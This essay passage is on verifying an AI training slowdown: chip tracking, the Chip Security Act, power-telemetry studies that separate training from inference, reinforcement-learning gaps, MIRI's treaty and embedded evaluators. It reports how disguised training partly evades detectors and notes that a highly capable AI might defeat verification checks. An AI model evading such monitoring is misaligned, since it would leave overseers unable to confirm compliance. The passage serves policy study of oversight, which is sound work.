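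When Nvidia introduced the software, companies could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the millions in use, and that Nvidia had not announced any penalties for refusing. If a neocloud went bankrupt and the buyer of its servers removed the software, inspectors would know the chips had stopped reporting but not where they had gone.

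Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Physical counts can be wrong too. In one case, smugglers allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors. US prosecutors say the smugglers diverted about $510 million of equipment to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to Exame. Inspectors therefore have to test whether the machines they count are real.

### The Chip Security Act

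Congress may soon require similar checks on every advanced AI chip exported from the United States. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 the necessary committee leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

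The final rules could still be weak. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42 to 0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to use location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it let the commerce secretary waive some requirements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text accepts "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is good, since a smuggler who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

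The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment, but two weeks later it decided to require its own tracking software abroad, which supports his account.

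Even a strict version of the act would be little help in checking a slowdown. It covers exported chips, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Location data also can't show whether a chip is training a model.

### Telling training from inference

A training slowdown leaves most chips running, because developers still have customers to serve. Inspectors therefore can't verify a slowdown just by checking that the chips are idle. They have to tell training apart from inference, ideally without reading the developer's code or its customers' messages.

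Three studies from 2026 try to do this using physical measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to recognise the patterns of training in these readings.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables, so they did not have to trust the owner's software. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the GPU updated the model's weights.

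In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in a data centre's total power use. Because the GPUs in a pretraining run pause together to exchange results, their combined power rises and falls about once a second. Their method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

| Study | Evidence | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
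|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs working together | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.1% of other work wrongly flagged | 43% to 87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
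| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

These results are promising, but nobody has shown that they hold in a real frontier data centre. The first two studies used far fewer GPUs than a frontier run, and the third used no power measurements from a data centre. Scale may help inspectors, since Rahman and Tajdari found training across several GPUs easier to detect than training on one. Disguising the training also cut its speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and the disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' method nearly doubled the compute needed in a small experiment.

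False alarms are a serious problem when most data centres obey the rules. Suppose inspectors use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on 1,000 data centres, ten of which are secretly training. At the tested error rates, they would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three quarters of the alarms would be false.

Watching for longer removes some errors. If each five-minute reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a site will have about three false alarms a day. By combining the readings, Kimpson and colleagues cut this to roughly one site in a thousand falsely flagged per day. Longer observation doesn't help when honest work looks like training, because their method detects a regular rhythm that large batches of inference can also produce.

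### The problem of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is probably the largest gap in this research, because none of the three studies lists it among the workloads tested. The chips that generate answers for scoring can be separate from the chips that update the weights, so an inspector watching only the chips that generate answers would see only inference.

Suppose a training run uses 80% of its GPU-hours to generate answers and 20% to update weights. If inspectors counted only the updates as training, they would underestimate the run's compute by a factor of five.

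Inspectors could compare the text a cluster generates with the text its customers receive, and ask what happened to the rest. They could also rerun randomly chosen declared jobs, as MIRI's draft allows. Both methods require access to the developer's records. The draft also suggests slower network connections between chips, since training needs much faster ones than inference. Slower connections would do less to stop reinforcement learning, because chips that generate answers only need to receive new weights occasionally.

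Some slowdowns are too narrow for any physical measurement to confirm. For example, a power meter could not have confirmed that Anthropic had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, because power readings don't distinguish risky environments from safe ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as the two become more alike and inference becomes more capable.

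### Devices that report or limit use

Inspectors can't rely on built-in readings if the owner can change them. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need hardware that protects the readings, signs them before sending them to inspectors, and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software. Other proposed devices would also block forbidden work. One of them, FlexHEG, is still at an early stage. It would sit next to the chip and record its operations, so that the owner could prove the chip had not done certain kinds of work.

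MIRI thinks secure devices would realistically take two to five years to develop, based on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two years, and inspectors would need to know where the chips were. For a slowdown that began in 2027, inspectors would therefore have to rely on visits, cameras and external meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

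### Responding to a breach

Inspectors have to act before a forbidden run finishes. Governments would update MIRI's register only every 90 days, and a large cluster can complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time, so inspectors who relied on the register alone could discover a breach too late.

Under MIRI's draft, officials could order a developer to pause a training run. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Governments could respond to serious breaches with sanctions and, if those failed, take direct action to disrupt the project. Few of these powers exist today. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that even Nvidia's tracking software can't disable a chip.

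The main danger at this stage is punishing an honest company. Shutting down 100,000 GPUs for a week would cost about $34 million at $2 per GPU-hour and cut off the company's customers. Inspectors should therefore respond to a power-meter alarm by first visiting or requesting records.

Employees may notice things that meters don't detect. In May, the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which still needed the House's approval, would also protect them from dismissal. A similar reward for reporting secret training could be one of the cheapest parts of a verification scheme.

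### MIRI's treaty and embedded evaluators

MIRI's treaty would restrict much more than the largest training runs. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would examine the code and data. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The treaty could also cap yearly chip production, so that a country leaving the agreement would not have a huge stock of chips.

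The treaty would restrict research too, because better algorithms would otherwise make the chip controls ineffective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the cluster size that inspectors must monitor falls at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three, so inspectors would have to look for single chips.

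Embedded evaluators would be a much lighter alternative. In his November essay, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, where they could read plans for training runs, inspect job records and question staff.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every country that joins | Developers that take part |
| What inspectors check | Chip production, ownership, location and use, plus research | Models, plans and job records |
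| Time needed to start | Probably years, including negotiations | Probably months |
| Reinforcement learning | Hard to detect from outside | Visible in honest and complete records |
| Main weakness | Needs agreement between the US and China | Misses secret work and outside developers |

Evaluators would be better placed to check the kinds of slowdown that companies carried out in 2026. They could confirm when Anthropic had originally planned to start its pretraining run, or which reinforcement learning environments it had paused. A slump would affect them less, because they would follow a few developers instead of millions of chips. But much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers, and evaluators would not see what happened there.

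Evaluators would also depend on the company's honesty. They could check its job records against electricity use and cloud bills, which would show whether a large group of chips had been running without a recorded job. These checks are probably enough for a pause of a few months among companies that want to prove they are complying. A slowdown lasting years, or one between rival governments, would also require chip counts and inspections of sites that nobody had offered for inspection.

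### Cost, secrecy, privacy and power

Inspectors would be fairly cheap. If 1,000 data centres each needed ten inspectors at $200,000 a year, they would cost $2 billion a year, less than 0.3% of what the four largest buyers expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Idle chips would cost far more. If owners had to switch off a million GPUs because nobody could verify how they were used, the owners would lose about $17.5 billion a year in rent, at $2 per GPU per hour.

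Companies would also worry about trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that this worry led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. It recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect secrets. That would work for checking power use or counting chips. But MIRI's draft would let both American and Chinese inspectors see a developer's training code, which few companies would accept willingly.

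Taking physical measurements protects privacy better than reading code, but not completely. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no customer messages, training data or model weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover parts of a model. An external meter that takes a few readings a second is therefore a safer choice than a probe that takes millions, provided the meter can still detect training.

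The hardest objection is that whoever controls a worldwide chip register, and perhaps a way to switch chips off, could use it against rivals or critics. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse its system, but replies that a private company with superintelligent AI might leave ten people or fewer in control of the technology. This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon much more than people who don't. MIRI also suggests narrow legal powers, public reporting and shared control between countries. Under the draft, the United States and China would each have a veto, while other countries would have no veto but would still have to open their data centres to inspection.

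A slump could bankrupt neoclouds and let the hyperscalers, which already own most of the world's AI compute, buy their chips. Inspection would then be easier, because there would be fewer owners to watch. But those owners would also have more influence over the inspectors, who would depend on them for access, records and technical help.
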